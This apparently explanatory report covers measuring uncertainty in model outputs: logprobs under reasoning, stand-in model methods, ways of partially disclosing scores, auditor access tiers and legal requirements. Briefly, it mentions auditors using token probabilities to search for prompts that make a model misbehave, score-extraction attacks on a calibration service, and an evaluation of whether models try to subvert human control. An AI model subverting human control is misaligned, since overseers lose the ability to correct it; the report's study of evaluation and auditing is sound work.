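Reasoning makes the final answer's logprobs less informative, because most of the uncertainty is in the earlier steps. Suppose a model works through a problem and concludes "so the total is 42". The probability that it then gives 42 as its answer will be close to 1, even if it made a mistake in the second line.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that longer reasoning can inflate a model's stated confidence, and suggests comparing it with the logprob of the answer token where the provider returns one. This may catch some errors, but when the reasoning has led the model to a wrong answer, both are likely to be high.

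A provider could also publish logprobs for the reasoning. In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much these would help, using eight open-weight models on mathematics problems. Measures that averaged over every token of the reasoning helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of about 0.73, but they were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.33 to 0.42.

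Li and colleagues propose a method that can work without the provider's scores. It uses two small open-weight models as stand-ins:

1. The main model solves a problem and shows its reasoning.
2. Both stand-ins process the same text. At each token, each of them computes its own probabilities for what comes next.
3. A formula measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and the user counts the tokens where the gap is large.
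4. The user converts the count $m$ into a confidence of $0.95 - 0.09m$, which stops falling at 0.05 when $m$ reaches 10.

The idea is that reasoning with many contested steps is more likely to be wrong. The study treated the large model DeepSeek-V3.2 as if its scores were hidden, and used two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, as stand-ins. On problems from four competitions, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.32 to 0.40, depending on how the model was asked for it. Counting contested steps reduced this to between 0.14 and 0.16 on the same responses, but was often worse at ranking correct responses above incorrect ones. In one case the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.67.

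Combining the two worked best. Li and colleagues raised the stated confidence to a power that grows with the count, so a confidence of 0.9 falls quickly when the stand-ins disagree often. In the same case, this cut the ECE from 0.41 to 0.06 and kept the AUROC at 0.86.

Those ECE figures probably don't match what a developer would see in practice. In the tests on open-weight models, average token probability had an ECE of 0.45 on problems that one model got right 76% of the time, and the same ECE on problems it got right 13% of the time. An overconfident score should have a much higher ECE on the harder problems. The researchers most likely drew equal numbers of right and wrong answers for the evaluation, so the figures are better for comparing methods than for predicting errors on real traffic.

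The same tests suggest that the main model's own token probabilities still help. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.75, and combining it with those probabilities raised this to 0.81.

The stand-ins also need the full text of the reasoning, which OpenAI hides. Users of OpenAI's reasoning models can only ask for the model's confidence or sample repeatedly, and they pay for the whole chain of reasoning with each sample. Asking for confidence can also make answers less accurate. When Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 state its confidence in the same response as its answer, its accuracy fell from 57.5% to between 45% and 52%. Asking in a separate request afterwards avoids this drop.

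### What each method costs

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) puts the cost of both logprobs and stated confidence at about one ordinary response, and the cost of sampling at one response per sample. In the studies above, the requirements were roughly these:

| Method | Responses per question | What else the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | 1 | A provider that returns them |
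| Stated confidence | 1, plus a short follow-up if asked separately | Labelled cases to correct overconfidence |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | 5 to 21 | A way to group answers by meaning |
| Conformal sets from repeated answers | About 7 to 30 | Labelled cases for calibration |
| Classifier on past answers | 1 or 21 | Thousands of labelled answers |
| Stand-in models | 1 | The full reasoning, and two small models to run |

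*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that output-only methods work with proprietary models and keep working when the model is upgraded. A developer who counts answers only has to recalibrate after an upgrade, while one who relies on logprobs can suddenly lose the whole method, as users of Gemini 3 did.

Scores are hardest to replace when a model picks from a short list without reasoning first, as in sorting documents. Repeated sampling does worst on this kind of task, and a company that sorts a million documents a month would have to pay for 5 to 21 million responses to use it. Stated confidence ranked answers less well than scores did in Kumaran's tests. For open-ended questions, sampling can match or beat scores if the user can afford it.

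OpenAI returns logprobs for GPT-6 Sol only when reasoning is off, so the scores remain available roughly where outsiders would miss them most. Google removed logprobs from Gemini 3, so they are unavailable even there. Users are worse off still when a provider publishes only a map's labels, because they have no model to sample.

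## Partial disclosure and what the law requires

A provider could let users measure uncertainty while withholding most of what rivals and attackers want. There are at least five ways to do this, and they differ a lot in what they protect and what users give up.

| Compromise | What it mainly protects | Effect on a user's prediction sets |
|---|---|---|
| Only the top few scores | Scores for the other labels | Small, unless the list often omits the true label |
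| Rounded scores | Fine numerical detail | Coverage holds, and sets stay the same or grow |
| Scores with added noise | Fine numerical detail, at some cost to anyone who needs exact scores | Coverage holds, but sets usually grow |
| A calibration service | All the scores, if the provider also protects the thresholds | Users get locally calibrated sets without seeing scores |
| Full scores for vetted parties | Scores from everyone else | Only the vetted parties can build their own sets |

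The conformal guarantee holds regardless of what the scores mean. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates's *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves it for any score function that doesn't depend on the order of the data, including functions that use truncated or rounded probabilities. Users keep their coverage if they treat calibration cases and new cases exactly the same way, though their prediction sets may be larger.

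### Only the top few scores

Truncation causes problems when it removes the true label's score. Suppose Google published only the top score for the Texas pixel, 0.482 for shrub and scrub. The other eight classes share the remaining 0.518, and any one of them could score as high as 0.482, so a cautious user would assign 0.482 to each. With a cut-off of 0.35, the prediction set would contain all nine classes, whereas the full scores would give {shrub and scrub, crops}.

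A pixel with a top score of 0.97 would still get a single label, because the other classes share only 0.03. So the user can tell easy pixels from hard ones, but can't see which classes are plausible for the hard ones.

Alternatively, the user can treat every missing label as impossible. With 200 labelled cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 181st-lowest nonconformity score, so up to 19 cases can lack a score for the true label. If 20 do, the threshold falls among the missing cases and every prediction set has to include every label. Xu and colleagues describe the same limit for sampled answers. Dropping the cases with missing scores from the calibration set would make the prediction sets smaller, but they would contain the true label less often than promised.

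Lists of the top 20 tokens seem long enough for many tasks. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) collected ratings from OpenAI models on a scale of six digits, and the top 20 tokens sometimes lacked one or more of those digits. The researchers gave each missing digit the lowest logprob on the list, then repeated the analysis with a probability of practically zero instead. The results barely changed, even for GPT-4.1 Nano, the model most affected.

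*HALT* (2026) reports that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 language models. The share was lower for the small model that Nie and colleagues tested, so users should check the share on their own task. Truncation also affects measures that use the whole distribution, such as entropy. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) groups all omitted tokens into a single "other" category, which probably makes the calculated entropy slightly too low.

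A provider can hide much more by returning the top logits instead of logprobs. Users can tell from logprobs how much probability the list leaves out, but logits show only how the listed tokens compare with each other. Nie and colleagues calculate how far two distributions could differ and still produce the same list. On average, they could differ by 17.6% of the probability with 20 logprobs, 90.8% with 20 logits, and 80.9% even with 100 logits.

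Some users would lose very little from that. A developer who sorts documents into six categories can apply softmax to the six logits and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. But the six logits alone would not show whether the model was about to write something outside those categories.

### Rounded scores

The district office in the earlier example got a cut-off of 0.35 from its 19 labelled pixels. If the provider rounds every class probability to the nearest 0.2, the pixel that set the cut-off has a published score of 0.4. The office then keeps every class published at 0.4 or above, including classes whose unrounded scores are as low as 0.3.

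A new pixel has scores of 0.62 for crops, 0.32 for shrub and 0.06 for grass. These exact scores give the prediction set {crops}, but the published scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.0 give {crops, shrub}.

Rounding can create ties but never reverses the order of two scores. The sets from rounded scores therefore always contain the sets from exact scores, and coverage can't fall. Ties can push coverage above the target, so the sets include more labels than they need. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) describes a way to fix this by settling ties at the threshold with a random draw.

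The guarantee fails if the user calibrates on exact scores and then applies the threshold to rounded ones. If the threshold is 0.45, a class that scores 0.48 belongs in the set, but the user wrongly leaves it out when its published score is rounded down to 0.4. A provider that starts rounding therefore has to tell its users, and they have to recalibrate.

Rounding probabilities to two decimal places distorts very small ones the most, and these matter when a model is overconfident. Rounding logprobs to one decimal place would be much better, because it would keep each probability within about 5% of its unrounded value, however small.

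Rounding can hide the numerical format of the logits, but it offers little protection for training data. Shokri and colleagues tried rounding and truncation as defences against membership inference, and neither stopped their attack.

### Added noise

Noise preserves coverage for much the same reason. If the provider draws the noise in the same way for every case, the noisy scores of the calibration cases and a new case are still exchangeable. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) gives a proof for independent cases with independent noise.

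The sets usually get larger because noise lowers the scores of some true labels and raises those of some wrong ones. Suppose a model always gives the true class 0.6 and two wrong classes 0.3 and 0.1. With exact scores, every set holds one label. If the provider adds a random number between −0.3 and 0.3 to each score, the user needs a cut-off of 0.36 to keep 90% of the true labels. The first wrong class passes that cut-off 40% of the time and the second about 7% of the time, so the sets hold 1.37 labels on average.

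Drawing new noise for each API request protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can send the same request 100 times and average the scores, which shrinks the noise to a tenth of its size. The provider can prevent this by adding the same noise each time it receives the same input, although an attacker could still change the input slightly to get new noise. For a published map, the provider would draw the noise only once.

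Noise also hurts people who use the probabilities for more than building prediction sets. Probabilities with noise of 0.3 are useless for deciding whether to spend $200 on a visit or risk losing $2,000 by missing a stand of pines. I would choose rounding over noise for most maps, since rounding at least never reverses the order of the classes.

### A service that calibrates for the user

The provider could also keep the scores private and do the calibration itself. Users would upload their labelled cases, and the provider would look up the scores and calculate a threshold. Users can't apply the threshold without the scores, so the provider would also have to apply it to new cases and return the prediction sets.

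Singh and colleagues have already built tools that run conformal prediction inside Google Earth Engine, so users don't have to download large amounts of data. Dynamic World's scores are public, but a company with a private network could offer the same calculation without revealing its scores. Users would get thresholds based on local labels, which worked much better than national ones in parts of Brazil.

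A carelessly designed version of the service would reveal the scores anyway. If a user uploads one labelled pixel and asks for 50% coverage, the threshold is exactly that pixel's nonconformity score. The user could recover all nine class probabilities by uploading the pixel nine times with a different label each time. Requiring more labelled pixels per upload would slow this down, but the threshold would still be the exact score of one of the pixels.

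Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Private Prediction Sets*, add noise to the threshold instead of the scores. Their aim is to protect the people in the calibration data, such as patients whose X-rays a hospital uses, but the noise would also make it harder to extract scores. The method sorts the nonconformity scores into bins and picks a bin edge at random, favouring those near the desired position. To make up for the randomness, it aims higher than usual, at the quantile

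$$\tilde{q} = \frac{(n+1)(1-\alpha)}{n(1-\gamma\alpha)} + \frac{2}{\varepsilon n}\ln\frac{m}{\gamma\alpha}$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled cases, $m$ the number of bins and $\gamma$ a setting between 0 and 1 that the provider can tune. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. With 1,000 labels, 100 bins, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a 90% target, the method aims for roughly the 92nd percentile, so the sets are only slightly larger than usual. With 200 labels, the formula gives more than 100%. The service would then have to aim for the very highest score, and the sets would be close to useless. Fewer bins would help somewhat. A later method, in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search* (2025), produced smaller sets than an existing private method in tests, but its coverage guarantee is approximate.

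Some users won't want to show the provider their labels. A hospital could replace a share $\beta$ of its diagnoses with random ones before uploading them. The provider can correct for this if it knows $\beta$, as *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) explains. Suppose the hospital randomises 20% of its labels across nine possible diagnoses, and the prediction sets contain 1.8 diagnoses on average. A random label then has a 1.8/9, or 20%, chance of falling inside a set. To cover 90% of the true labels, the provider should choose the threshold that covers 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%, or 76%, of the uploaded labels.

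A calibration service leaves users dependent on the provider in another way. They can test the prediction sets on their own held-back labels, but they can't try a different nonconformity score, merge classes as Valle and colleagues did, or get new sets if the provider closes the service.

### Full scores for auditors and researchers

Most proposals for graded access to language models concern safety audits, but they also cover token probabilities. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (only queries and answers), grey-box access (some internal information) and white-box access (everything, including the weights). It counts token probabilities as grey-box information. Auditors can use them to guide a search for prompts that make a model misbehave, because a small rise in the probability of a harmful answer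 shows that the search is getting closer.

Google took the opposite view when it lobbied on the EU AI Act in 2021. It said there would always be better ways than source code access to check a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because such access shows how the system behaves in practice, and examines which audits need more access.

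Bucknall and Trager's 2023 report on structured access proposed giving researchers deeper access through controlled interfaces, so that the weights never leave the provider. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, develop this into three levels of access, the second of which adds logprobs and logits. They argue that logprobs give more accurate estimates than repeated sampling. For example, an auditor would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing a one-word answer that a model gives once in 10,000 tries. A single response with enough logprobs could show that answer's probability directly.

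Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that logprobs can reveal a model's hidden dimension. They suggest temporary accounts, records of what evaluators did and non-disclosure agreements. These safeguards suit a few audit teams much better than thousands of developers.

This classification treats logprobs as more sensitive than the market does. OpenAI returns them to any developer who uses GPT-6 Sol with reasoning off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, in practice, grey-box access for outside auditors is still highly limited and at the developer's discretion.

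Vetted access also does little for ordinary users. An auditor with full scores could report that a model's answers are right 70% of the time when it scores them at 0.9. But a hospital that never sees the scores couldn't tell which of the answers it received were scored at 0.9.

### The evaluator agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work much more closely with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

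The stated aims of these agreements don't include measuring calibration or giving users better uncertainty estimates. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic probably covers scores if METR asks for them. It is harder to guess whether evaluators at OpenAI could get scores, because NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

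Even if evaluators see scores, the public may not learn much from them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions.

### What the rules ask for

None of the main rules for these products requires a provider to publish scores.

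| Text | Whom it binds | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Accuracy figures, and help with interpreting outputs |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Technical documentation for companies that build on the model |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on AI-enabled devices | Nobody, since it only makes recommendations to manufacturers | Accuracy figures with confidence intervals |
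| Climate Action Reserve's US forest protocol | Developers of projects that want its credits | The sampling error of the project's carbon estimate |

### The EU AI Act

High-risk systems under the Act include many used for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Article 15 requires their providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include, where applicable, information that helps the organisations using a system to interpret its output. If a system displays a score of 0.9, its provider should arguably explain whether that means a 90% chance of being correct. But a provider whose system displays only a label doesn't have to add a score, and neither article gives outside auditors a right to one.

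Article 15 could even give providers a reason to withhold scores, because it requires them, where appropriate, to protect high-risk systems against confidentiality attacks. Membership inference is one such attack.

The Act originally applied both articles to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, neither article applies yet.

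Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Annex XII lists the minimum information, including the format of inputs and outputs, but not logprobs, calibration or even accuracy. It does list the model's architecture and number of parameters, which reveal more than the hidden dimension that researchers extracted from logprobs. However, Article 53 lets providers protect trade secrets.

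A company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model may have a better chance of getting logprobs under Article 25, which requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the product's maker needs to comply with the Act. A maker of diagnostic software could argue that it needs logprobs to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. It would still have to persuade the supplier, because the article doesn't mention logprobs.

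The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to covering auditors' access to probability outputs. Its signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean access that follows best practice, matches the state of the art or is more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret "state of the art" as grey-box access, which would include logprobs, but the code doesn't say this. The code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

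### Medical devices in the United States

In its main guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued as a draft in January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and break it down by patient group. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, but manufacturers who need the FDA's permission to sell a device have good reason to follow it.

A confidence interval of this kind measures uncertainty about an average. If a device detects 91% of tumours, with an interval from 88% to 94%, a doctor learns how precisely the manufacturer measured that rate. The interval is the same for an obvious tumour and a faint shadow. A class probability or a prediction set could distinguish the two scans, but a manufacturer can follow the recommendation on confidence intervals without providing either.

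### Carbon credits

Carbon-credit schemes go further than the AI rules by tying money to uncertainty. The Climate Action Reserve's protocol for forests in the United States is somewhat more generous than the lower-end rule that Singh and colleagues describe. It deducts only the part of the carbon estimate's sampling error, at 90% confidence, that exceeds 5%. If a developer estimates 100,000 tonnes with an error of 12%, the protocol deducts 7% and counts 93,000 tonnes, whereas the lower-end rule would count 88,000. If the error exceeds 20%, the protocol counts no tonnes.

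The developer can calculate the sampling error from field plot measurements, without a model's scores. The protocol also places no duties on the makers of tree-height maps, so it doesn't entitle a developer who relies on such a map to a low and a high estimate for each pixel.
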